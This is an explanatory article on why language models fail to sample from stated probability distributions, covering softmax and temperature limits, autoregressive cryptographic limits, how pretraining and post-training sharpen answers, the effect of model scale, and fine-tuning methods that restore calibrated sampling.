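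Networks with random, untrained weights showed the same pattern, so pretraining can't be its cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the transformer design or the softmax is responsible, but leave the question open. The softmax bottleneck would be consistent with the pattern, because a random target of moderate entropy requires particular probabilities for a very large number of unrelated tokens, while a nearly uniform target requires only nearly equal probabilities.

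A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable input exists, especially because the outcome depended on the starting point. The high errors are therefore evidence that some distributions are hard to reach, which is the weaker sense of a fundamental limit. The low errors are more conclusive because finding an input that works proves that the network can output the distribution, though not that an instruction in ordinary language would have the same effect. Errors were generally larger when the researchers restricted the search to real tokens.

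### Settings that the network cannot see

Some strict limits come from the software around the network. With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), the same prompt always gives the same answer, apart from rounding differences, so a model asked to simulate a coin with 70% heads can do no better than answer heads every time. String Seed of Thought also fails under greedy decoding, because the model writes the same string in every call. Putting a different random number in each prompt still works.

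Other temperatures allow a random draw but change its probabilities. As calculated earlier, a model that gives exactly 70% heads at a temperature of 1 gives about 80% at 0.6. If the network received the temperature T as an input, it could compensate with a logit gap of T × ln(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.51 at 0.6. But it doesn't, so a direct answer has the same logit gap at every temperature. The best compromise between temperatures of 0.6 and 1 is a gap of about 0.64, which gives 74% heads at 0.6 and 65% at 1. A fixed gap is right at both temperatures only for a fair coin, whose gap is zero.

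Sampling at a temperature below 1 can distort even a uniform distribution if the answers take several tokens. Suppose that a network writes numbers from 1 to 100 digit by digit and has learned the digit probabilities perfectly at a temperature of 1. After "1", the digit "0" has twice the probability of any other option because it leads to both 10 and 100. A temperature of 0.6 exaggerates this difference, so 10 and 100 each come up about 1.5% of the time, while every other number stays just below 1%.

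No training can make one set of logits correct at every unknown temperature. The operator can easily avoid this problem by fixing the temperature at 1 and turning off truncation, or by stating the temperature in the prompt and training the model to adjust for it.

### Answers that are hard to write from left to right

A more basic limit comes from generating text one token at a time. Suppose a prompt asks for two random 300-digit primes and their product. The model can choose the primes and then multiply them if the primes come first, but if the product has to come first, it must write a number and then find its factors.

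An efficient generator that wrote a large number followed by its factors, with the right probabilities, would break much of today's encryption, which relies on factoring being hard. Anyone could place a large number at the start of the answer, as if the generator had written it, and let the generator continue. Only the true factors can follow, so the generator would print them. No efficient method for factoring such numbers on ordinary computers is known. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) credits this example to Wu (2023).

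An ordinary program avoids this problem by storing the primes while it prints the product. A transformer also stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, but it computes them from the visible text, so they can't contain a secret random choice. Arnon and colleagues extend the example to all one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If f is such a function and X is random, a program can easily sample the pair (f(X), X), but no efficient left-to-right generator can. Their proof allows any efficient calculation at each step, even one chosen with full knowledge of the target distribution, so better training would not help.

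They also give a general test for which distributions have this problem, which compares how unpredictable each next token looks to an efficient observer with how unpredictable it really is. For example, when a text gives the product of two large primes and then the factors, the digits of the factors look random to such an observer, although the product already determines them. An efficient left-to-right generator can produce a distribution only if this difference, added up over the whole answer, is small.

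Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, a program can quickly sample some distributions for which every efficient autoregressive model has an excess loss (the KL divergence KL(target ‖ model)) that grows at least linearly with output length. A large divergence doesn't always have visible consequences, however. Arnon and colleagues show that efficient autoregressive models can't faithfully sample the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. But a model could print independent fair bits instead, and by definition no efficient test could distinguish them from the generator's output.

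Adding a condition to an easy distribution can create a similar difficulty. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, unless P = NP, there is an efficient autoregressive model and an easily checked condition for which the following holds: no efficient autoregressive model can generate exactly those of the first model's outputs that meet the condition. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.)

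The limit depends on the order of writing and on whether the model has hidden memory. A generator that can insert tokens anywhere could write the primes first and then put the product in front of them. A model with a private chain of thought could choose the primes there and then write the answer in the requested order. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that language models with such intermediate text can represent the same family of distributions as probabilistic Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can make random choices. The limit therefore applies to direct answers, and it holds only if the cryptographic assumptions are true.

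In ordinary use, something similar may happen when a model has to write a puzzle before its solution. It doesn't happen with a coin, a die or a list of options with stated probabilities, because the model can find the probability of each next token by adding numbers already in the prompt.

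## How pretraining and post-training produce the bias

There are model weights that handle coins, dice and short lists correctly, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Pretraining leaves a mild bias towards certain answers. Post-training makes this bias much stronger in the Llama, Qwen and OLMo models that researchers have tested at both stages.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, the loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If token x follows a certain context in a share q(x) of cases, the average loss there is

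−Σ q(x) ln p(x)

This is the cross-entropy, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities p equal the frequencies q. The frequencies q describe what people wrote next, which can differ from what the text asked for. Suppose people answer "7" to 30% of requests for a random number from 1 to 10, and give each of the other nine numbers equally often. A model that gave each number a probability of 10% would have an average loss about 0.15 higher than one that matched people's frequencies.

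In the 1970s, psychologists described a preference for 7 among college students. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that 7 was also the most common answer from Llama 3.1's base models.

### Why spread-out distributions take longer to learn

Pretraining also has more trouble with distributions that have many likely outcomes. Zucchet and colleagues analyse a single context in which k of the d tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely to come next. All logits start at zero, and training raises those of the k correct tokens above the rest by a gap Δ, which obeys

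(k²/d)(exp(Δ) − 1) + (k(d − k)/d)Δ = t

Here t is the number of training steps times the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The KL divergence, with the target as its first argument, first falls as ln(d/k) − t/k and is roughly k/t late in training. Progress is slower for large k because each correct token appears in only one of every k examples.

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the equation gives a divergence of 0.01 when t reaches about 230 for a fair coin, 1,100 for ten digits and 108,000 for a thousand names. Part of this increase would occur with any learner. Someone who counts outcomes needs 29 draws on average to see all ten digits, and about 7,500 to see all of a thousand equally likely names.

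The equation assumes that training uses the exact probabilities, but real text shows only one next token at a time. Each token pushes up its own logit, so the logits of equally likely tokens scatter around their average until later examples pull them back. These effects balance at an extra KL divergence of

η(k − 1)/(4k)

where η is the learning rate. The main text of the paper gives this noise floor as (k − 1)/(4k), which looks like a permanent error of up to 0.25, but that version sets η to 1. The appendix keeps η in the formula and derives it for small η.

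For a fair coin, the noise floor corresponds to a typical error of √η in the logit gap, where η is the learning rate. At η = 1 the error is 1, enough to turn 50/50 into 73/27. At η = 0.01 it is 0.1, which shifts the probability by only 2.5 percentage points. (This η applies to the logits of one context, so it isn't comparable with the learning rates that developers publish.) Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which also lowers the floor, so the noise isn't a fundamental limit. The noise also has no preferred direction, so it can't explain why different models share the same favourite numbers.

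Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on the small transformers described earlier, which were trained on text where each word depended only on the previous two. The standard version had 4 million parameters and trained on about 100 million words. They measured each distribution's spread by its effective support size, the exponential of its entropy, which is roughly the number of outcomes that share the probability. Among word pairs that were equally common in training, the error grew with the effective support size.

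More parameters or more training steps reduced the error by a similar factor for all pairs. Training on the full list of probabilities instead of one sampled word at a time reduced the error mostly for pairs with many possible continuations, as the noise theory predicts. The researchers saw no sign of the slow early phase, probably because even their shortest run had passed it.

The true probabilities of natural text are unknown, so the researchers used the base version of OLMo-2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as a stand-in for them and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version diverged from it. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the divergence again rose with the effective support size, but the squared correlation reached only 0.37. This evidence is weaker because the larger model makes errors too, and the frequency estimates are unreliable for rare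 contexts.

However, the two models agreed closely on some rare contexts. In 61% of these, the latest token had appeared earlier in the same text with the same continuation, compared with 11% elsewhere. A general copying rule was enough to predict the next token, so the models didn't have to learn each context separately. A rule that converts a stated probability into a logit gap could also make learning each context separately unnecessary.

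Slow learning is a poor explanation for an assistant that says "heads" every time, because a coin has only two outcomes to learn and the small transformers described earlier made the opposite error of being too random.

### The same models before and after post-training

Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning in two post-trained models, asked for a uniform digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first answer token. They then did the same with the base models. The last column of the table is calculated from their published probabilities:

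| Model | Probability of the favourite digit | Total variation distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 0.77 |
| OLMo3-7B-Base | 13.6% | 0.11 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69.4% | 0.65 |

The base models are much closer to uniform, but they would still fail a chi-squared test. With 1,024 draws from OLMo's base model, χ² would be about 80, well above the 1% critical value of 21.7 for ten outcomes. The probabilities are also rescaled to the ten digits, which leaves out any invalid replies. In OLMo's base model, 7 is the fourth most likely digit, after 4, 3 and 5, so people's preference for 7 can't be the whole source of the bias.

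West and Potts compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each version for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times further from uniform than the base models' by chi-square divergence, and Meta's own Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. In lists of ten numbers, the base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. The post-trained models most often produced lists with no repeats, which resembles how people fake randomness.

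They also had the models play hide and seek with seven hiding places against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest place. Three of the post-trained versions came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies, and the last is reinforcement learning. The models won this share of rounds:

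| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| Tulu, after DPO | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full recipe | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Perfectly random choice | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the loss between the base model and the full Tulu recipe, DPO for most of the rest, and reinforcement learning for very little. Other work attributes the loss almost entirely to DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and DPO reduced it. However, Liu measured differences in meaning between answers to factual questions, and a model can lose its randomness in a game without losing variety in its factual answers.

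The effect of supervised fine-tuning probably depends on its examples, because fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining and so teaches the model the frequencies in its own data. If most of the example replies to "pick a random number" contain a 7, the model will learn to say 7. Similarly, Hamilton and Mimno (cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*) traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no built-in tendency towards too little or too much variety, and the direction of the error varied with the model and dataset.

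### Why a reward favours a single answer

Reinforcement learning draws answers from the model, scores each one and makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the model says "heads" with probability p, its expected reward is

p × r(heads) + (1 − p) × r(tails)

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at p = 1 if heads earns more and at p = 0 if tails does. With more than two answers, a mixture still can't beat the best single answer, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

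If both answers earn the same reward, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, so 70% heads scores no better than 100%. The simplest form of reinforcement learning can then drift away from a good mixture by chance, because each rewarded "heads" makes the next one more likely. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a fair coin's logit gap initially moves by 0.1 per draw. After 100 draws, a gap of about 1 is typical, which corresponds to a 73/27 split. The steps get smaller as the coin becomes more lopsided, so it tends to stay lopsided. Many methods avoid this drift by subtracting an average reward before each update, so that equal rewards change nothing.

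Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is the starting distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each p(y) to zero, with the probabilities still adding up to 1, gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The optimum is now a mixture, but small differences in reward can make it very uneven. Suppose the model starts at 50/50 and the reward for heads is 0.1 higher than for tails. At β = 0.05, the odds of heads are multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, which gives 88/12. At β = 0.5 the split is 55/45, and at β = 0.01 heads comes up 99.995% of the time.

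From a 50/50 start with β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.05 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.042, would give exactly 70/30. But the right gap depends on the stated probability, the starting model and β, and an ordinary rating of a single reply is not adjusted for any of these. If all valid answers earn the same reward, the optimum is the starting distribution, including any bias it already had.

### A preference for typical text

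Equally good answers may not earn equal rewards in practice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate replies prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a reply is by its log-probability under the base model:

r(y) = true quality + α ln p₀(y)

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

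p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

For answers of equal quality, any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the starting distribution just as a temperature of 1/γ would.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether the more probable reply was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Increasing the difference in log-probability from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised a reply's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

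A second test ran five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the preferred replies may have been better, and one dataset's ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. Even the HelpSteer test controls only for correctness. Clear writing may be both more helpful and more probable, so part of α may reflect quality.

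Typicality bias could explain why GPT-4o always chose the likelier option in the 70/30 test, even after the experimenters swapped the probabilities. With α = 0.57 and, for illustration, β = 0.05, γ is 12.4. A model that initially followed a 70/30 instruction perfectly would then give the likelier answer 99.997% of the time.

The digit probabilities for OLMo fit the theory less well. Sharpening can't change the order of the answers, so the base model's favourite should remain the favourite:

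| Digit | Base model | Base model sharpened with γ = 12.4 | OLMo3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.2% | 31% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 13.6% | 46% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 14% | 8.3% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 7% | 15.5% |

The same four digits lead before and after post-training, as the theory predicts, but 4 falls from first place to fourth. No value of γ can produce this drop, so something else must have favoured 3 over 4, such as the example replies or small differences in reward. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.14 would be enough.

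### Asking for the distribution instead

Zhang and colleagues also propose a prompt that works around the sharpening. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A sharpened model still gives its most typical reply, but the typical reply to this request is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

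One of their experiments comes closer to matching a distribution. Models played people whom a persuader asks to donate to a charity, and the researchers compared the donations with those in 200 real conversations. The spread of donations was more like the human one when the models listed several possible replies at each turn and the reply was drawn from that list. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations.

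Models can evidently still produce much of the variety after post-training, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o describes distributions far better than it samples from them. But as a sampling method, the prompt has the same weakness as batch generation, and a program still has to pick one answer at random if the user needs a single draw.

### Rewards for groups of answers

The straight-line argument applies only when the reward scores one answer at a time. Suppose instead that training scores N independent answers together and subtracts the squared difference between their share of heads and 0.7. The expected reward is then

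−(p − 0.7)² − p(1 − p)/N

This is a curve with its peak between 0 and 1, at

p = (0.7 − 0.5/N)/(1 − 1/N)

For groups of two, the best policy is to produce heads 90% of the time, because a lopsided coin reduces the noise in the observed share. The best rate is 72.2% for groups of ten and 70.2% for groups of 100. This kind of reward can therefore teach a model to follow a stated probability if the groups are large enough or the formula corrects for the noise.

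Existing methods mostly reward variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists DivPO, which keeps good but rare replies in the training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise. A method by Chung and colleagues gives more weight to unique answers. These methods could make a model less repetitive, but none is designed to produce a prescribed distribution, such as 70% heads and 30% tails. A reward for rare answers could push that split towards 50/50.

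Generative flow networks come closer because they train a model to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Rewards of 7 for heads and 3 for tails would produce the 70/30 coin. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way in 2024, with random number generation as a motivating example. Gu and colleagues call the results promising but say it is unclear whether such training can be part of general post-training without losing its effect on diversity or weakening the model's other abilities.

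## Whether larger and newer models sample better

Many weaknesses of early language models faded as developers built larger ones, so the bias in random answers might fade too. A new release often has more parameters, more training and different post-training. The first two changes could help a model learn the right probabilities. But post-training increased the bias in the models that researchers tested before and after it, so a newer model could easily be worse than the one it replaces.

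### Released models of different sizes

The longest series of model sizes comes from Baldelli and colleagues, who tested 12 models before and after training them to sample. The results below are from before that training. The researchers label these models "Base", but their developers had already post-trained all of them.

In one test, researchers made 102 open-ended requests, such as "Name a random city", 100 times each. They counted how many first tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability, and what share of the 100 answers were distinct. Another test used requests for numbers from 12 families of distributions. Its error is the W₁ distance between the valid answers and the target distribution, divided by the width of the interval containing the central 90% of the target's probability.

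| Model | First tokens covering 90% | Distinct answers | Valid numbers | Numeric error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45 | 56.9% | 9.5% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 22.5% | 84.8% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 11.9% | 92.9% | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 9.5% | 93.3% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 10.9% | 95.5% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 5.5 | 13.3% | 69.1% | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.6 | 6.9% | 95.0% | 0.37 |
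| Gemma-3 12B | 3.3 | 7.4% | 94.9% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.3 | 5.8% | 87.2% | 0.24 |

On open-ended requests, the larger models gave much less varied answers. In Qwen3, most of the drop in variety came between the two smallest models, and variety changed little above 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2, the number of different first tokens fell from 85 to 29 between the 1B and 3B models. These requests have no exact target distribution, but some results are clearly too narrow. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time.

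The numeric error, by contrast, was lowest in the largest model of each family, but larger models may have become better at finding the middle of a distribution without becoming better at drawing from it. A program that always returned the mean of a Gaussian would have a W₁ of 0.80 standard deviations. Dividing this by the width of the Gaussian's central 90%, which is 3.29 standard deviations, gives an error of 0.24. Always returning the median would give an error of 0.22 for a Poisson distribution with mean 4 and 0.28 for a uniform distribution. Qwen3-14B and the two largest Gemma models therefore did about as well as a program that returns the same central value every time.

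Size evidently doesn't predict performance on a third test, the exam-question task described earlier, which had a stated target. Qwen3's total variation distance from an even spread of answer positions fell from 0.31 at 1.7B to 0.19 at 4B, then rose to 0.24 at 8B and 0.28 at 14B. Llama 3.2 3B was the most even of the 12 models, at 0.07, while Gemma-3 27B scored 0.28. A perfect sampler would average about 0.02 with 1,000 questions.

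### Why a small model's variety may be noise

Qwen3-0.6B had by far the most varied answers in its family, but fewer than one in ten of its replies contained a valid number. A model that can't reliably interpret the prompt spreads probability over many tokens, including wrong ones. The count of first tokens includes both plausible answers and mistakes, so either can raise it.

KL divergence can also favor a model that mostly gives irrelevant answers. Suppose the target is ten equally likely digits. One model puts 90% of its probability on irrelevant tokens and splits the rest evenly among the digits. Another puts 0.001% on each of nine digits and nearly all the rest on the tenth. With the target as the first argument, the divergence is 2.3 for the first model and 8.1 for the second, even though nine in ten of the first model's replies aren't digits. This may be why Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest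 divergence of the five Qwen3 models, at 2.7, compared with 6.5 for the 1.7B model and 3.3 for the 14B model.

NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, partly tests whether the variety is useful. A classifier groups ten replies to the same prompt by meaning, and a reward model scores their quality. The utility score counts only the first reply in each group. On the benchmark's 100 curated prompts, the average number of groups fell from 8.9 for Qwen3-0.6B to 3.3 for Qwen3-14B, while utility rose from 2.8 to 3.9. Much of the smallest model's variety was therefore of little value. But from Gemma-3 1B to 27B, both measures fell, the number of groups from 3.8 to 2.0 and utility from 3.5 to 2.8. The larger Gemma model seems to have lost some good answers as well as bad ones.

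### Size and post-training change together

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because developers may also use different training text and post-training for models of different sizes. Even the same training could affect a larger model more, since it can learn the preferred style of answer more exactly.

Post-training alone can have a very large effect. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, using exact probabilities instead of samples. For a random integer from 1 to 30, the total variation distance from uniform was 0.135 for the base version of Gemma-3 4B and 0.966 for the post-trained version, out of a possible 0.967. Post-training increased the distance in all 15 pairs. The prompts differed, since the base models saw two worked examples and the post-trained models received a chat message with the start of the answer filled in. Even so, the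 smallest Gemma model in the earlier table could easily be more varied than the largest because post-training affected it less.

West and Potts come closest to separating the effect of size from that of post-training, because they tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes. On the task described earlier of generating a single random integer, the 70B model's outputs were further from uniform than the 8B model's in every version, including the base model.

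Games gave a different result. The models played 500 games of rock-paper-scissors, each with ten rounds, against a program that could read their probabilities and chose the move most likely to win. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, which would be about 0 for a perfectly random player:

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 |
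| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 |

The larger model did better in the base and Tulu versions but much worse in Meta's Llama-Instruct. The hide-and-seek results described earlier showed the same pattern. The effect of size depended on the post-training recipe, and someone testing only Llama-Instruct would have concluded that larger models are more predictable.

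This evidence is still thin. It covers one model family at two sizes, and West and Potts ran the 70B models at reduced numerical precision to fit them on their hardware, which could have affected the probabilities slightly. No published work appears to test base models of many sizes on stated targets such as a 70/30 coin.

### What p-values hide about newer releases

Gu and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. All four failed every test, and the researchers concluded that larger or more advanced models don't fix the problem. But the near-zero p-values don't show how large the errors were. For the uniform digits, some p-values are reported only as "below 10⁻³⁰⁰", a result a model would get whether it answered 7 in half of its calls or in all of them.

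For the continuous targets, the size of the error can be recovered from the p-value. With N answers, the p-value of a KS test is approximately

p = 2 exp(−2ND²)

where D is the largest gap between the cumulative curves. Solving for D with N = 1,024 gives:

| Target | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

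These figures assume that every answer was valid, and the approximation makes the largest gaps about 0.02 too high. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03, and a program that always returned the median would score 0.5. Quadrupling the size of Qwen3 made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Pro's error was less than half its predecessor's on the Gaussian target and about two thirds of it on the uniform one. The improvement on the Gaussian doesn't show in the rounded p-values, because 10⁻¹⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁴² both round to zero. Google has not published the models' sizes, so the improvement could come from size, training text or post-training.

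Newer releases did not always sample better. In the server-guarding test, Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least-favoured server in 3.4% of calls, against a target of 25%, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 0.1%. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a larger error than the older GPT-4o on five of the six targets tabulated earlier.

There seem to be no published sampling tests of the strongest current models, and it would be risky to infer from tests of other models that they sample better or worse. A developer could change the results in a single release by adding sampling tasks to post-training, without making the model any larger.

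### Why seeded sampling improves with size

Size helps much more clearly when the prompt supplies a random number. In the conversion test described earlier, only the Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters produced accurate Gaussian draws.

This is compatible with the lack of steady progress in direct sampling, because the two tasks require opposite behaviour at the final token. In seeded sampling, the model is supplied with a number and should give nearly all of the probability to the one correct answer. Larger models do this more often because they are better at arithmetic and at following a procedure. In direct sampling, the model must leave the probability spread over several answers, and concentrating it on any one of them makes the result worse. A model that concentrates probability more strongly can therefore improve at seeded sampling and get worse at direct sampling.

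Size helps less consistently with String Seed of Thought, in which the model writes its own random string. Baldelli and colleagues tested the method on six of their distribution families. Gemma-3 gave valid answers in 45% of replies at 1B, 9% at 4B, 91% at 12B and 97% at 27B. Qwen3 did so in 48% at 1.7B, 4% at 4B, 8% at 8B and 60% at 14B. Among valid answers, the method reduced the numeric error from 0.25 to 0.16 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.22 to 0.18 for Gemma-3 27B, but raised it from 0.22 to 1.26 for Gemma-3 12B. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, so some of the invalid ones may have been cut off before the answer.

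### Whether scale helps "only asymptotically"

Zucchet and colleagues write that scaling makes spread-out distributions easier to learn, but "only asymptotically". By the formula given earlier, the error late in training is roughly k/t for k equally likely tokens and an amount of training t, so doubling t halves the error but never brings it to zero. For ten equally likely digits at t = 10,000, the formula gives a KL divergence of about 0.001, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.02, an error few users would notice.

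In one set of experiments with small transformers, the benefit of adding parameters levelled off in the largest models because the researchers kept the length of training fixed. Larger embeddings mainly helped with contexts that had many possible next words. A developer who increases only the parameter count may therefore see little benefit.

The researchers also argue that even the largest models fail to learn part of the distribution of natural text. This is plausible for rare contexts that have little in common with others, but the argument applies less to coin flips, where one rule covers every stated probability.

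The error in this theory is the distance from the training text, not from the distribution stated in the prompt, which is a bigger problem for the hope that scale will fix sampling. In the earlier example, people answer 7 in 30% of cases, so a base model of any size that learned their text perfectly would have a total variation distance of 0.2 from uniform. A smaller model that had learned people's habits less well could be closer to uniform. This may be why the 70B base model of Llama 3.1 did worse than the 8B one on single numbers, since 7 was the most common answer from both. If so, models with more parameters and more text of the same kind would reproduce the human bias more faithfully, and removing it would require training examples whose answers follow the stated probabilities.

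## How far fine-tuning removes the failure

Further training can undo much of the bias, at least in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, gave the first clear demonstration. (They are a different group from the one that proposed verbalized sampling.) They asked three assistants for a random number from 1 to 10, and both Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B answered 5 more than 60% of the time. The researchers then trained each model to minimise

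−Σ p*(y) ln p(y)

The loss is a sum over every valid answer y, where p*(y) is the answer's target probability and p(y) is the probability the model gives the whole answer. It is lowest when the two distributions match. Training took at most 50 steps and adjusted a set of added weights that was less than 0.1% of the model's size. Llama 2's effective support size rose from 2.9 to 9.9, out of a possible 10.

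The effect carried over to other requests. The researchers used six kinds of task (first names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations), trained on five and tested on the sixth. Answers to the sixth became much more varied in all three models, although for countries and fruits the gain was clearly smaller than when training included the task. They also asked Llama 2 for 1,000 invented biographies. Of the 1,000 people the original model invented, 966 were female and 764 were born in 1985. After training on the six tasks, which included no biographies, these figures fell to 762 and 211.

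This training taught the models to spread their answers out, which is easier than following stated probabilities. According to Baldelli and colleagues, who later reused the training data, every target distribution in it is uniform. A model could therefore learn to spread its answers evenly whenever a prompt mentions randomness, without using the stated probabilities, and it would still fail to simulate a coin weighted 70/30.

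### Training on stated distributions

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on distributions of many shapes. Each prompt names a distribution, gives its parameters and asks for exactly one random number. A program lists the valid answers, rounded to five decimals, and calculates each one's probability. The researchers compared two ways of training a model to match these probabilities.

The soft-target method uses the digit-by-digit calculation described earlier to find q(v | s), the target probability of each next token v after each beginning s of an answer. The loss at that point is the KL divergence from the model's own probabilities p:

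Σ q(v | s) ln(q(v | s) / p(v | s))

The program draws one answer from the target and averages this loss over all its tokens, including the end marker.

The hard-target method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The program draws an answer from the target distribution, and the loss is the average of −ln p(t) over the answer's tokens t. Training uses only these sampled answers, which occur in the right proportions, and not the probabilities themselves.

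Soft-target and hard-target training both move the model toward the prescribed distribution. Suppose the model should answer 1 with probability 0.7. The slope of the soft-target loss with respect to the logit gap is P(1) − 0.7, so training stops changing the gap once P(1) reaches 0.7. The slope of the hard-target loss is P(1) − 1 when the sampled answer is 1, and P(1) when it is 0. This also averages to P(1) − 0.7 over many draws, but the individual slopes are noisy, so hard-target training needs more examples.

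The researchers applied both methods to 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. In Qwen3-8B, the adapters amount to about 0.2% of the weights. On four A100 chips, soft-target training took 189 steps and a median of 1.8 minutes, while hard-target training took 1,988 steps and a median of 18 minutes.

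The training set had 1,988 prompts from 24 families of distributions. The test set had another 12 families with three parameter settings each. Some of these overlap with the training families. For example, one test case, the chi distribution with two degrees of freedom, is identical to a Rayleigh distribution with scale 1, and the training set covered Rayleigh distributions with scales from 0.5 to 2. Other test families are more demanding. One is a mixture of four Gaussians, although no training family has more than one peak inside its range. Two others, the Bernoulli distribution (a biased coin) and a choice among six outcomes with probabilities stated in the prompt, closely resemble the coins and dice of earlier sections.

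### What improved

The table uses the same numeric error as the earlier comparison of model sizes, W₁ divided by the width of the target's central 90%. "New parameters" means distribution families seen in training, but with parameter values outside the training range, such as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 when the training values went no higher than 2.

| Model | Held-out families, original | Soft | Hard | New parameters, original | Soft | Hard |
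|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Across all 12 models, the median improvement on held-out families was slightly more than a factor of two with either method. On new parameters, it was about a factor of two with soft targets and four with hard targets. A program that always returns the same central value has an error of at least 0.24 on a Gaussian, so an error of 0.10 means the trained models' answers vary in roughly the right way.

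Larger models also began to do consistently better. With hard targets, the error on held-out families fell with each increase in model size, from 0.21 to 0.12 in Qwen3 and from 0.29 to 0.12 in Gemma 3.

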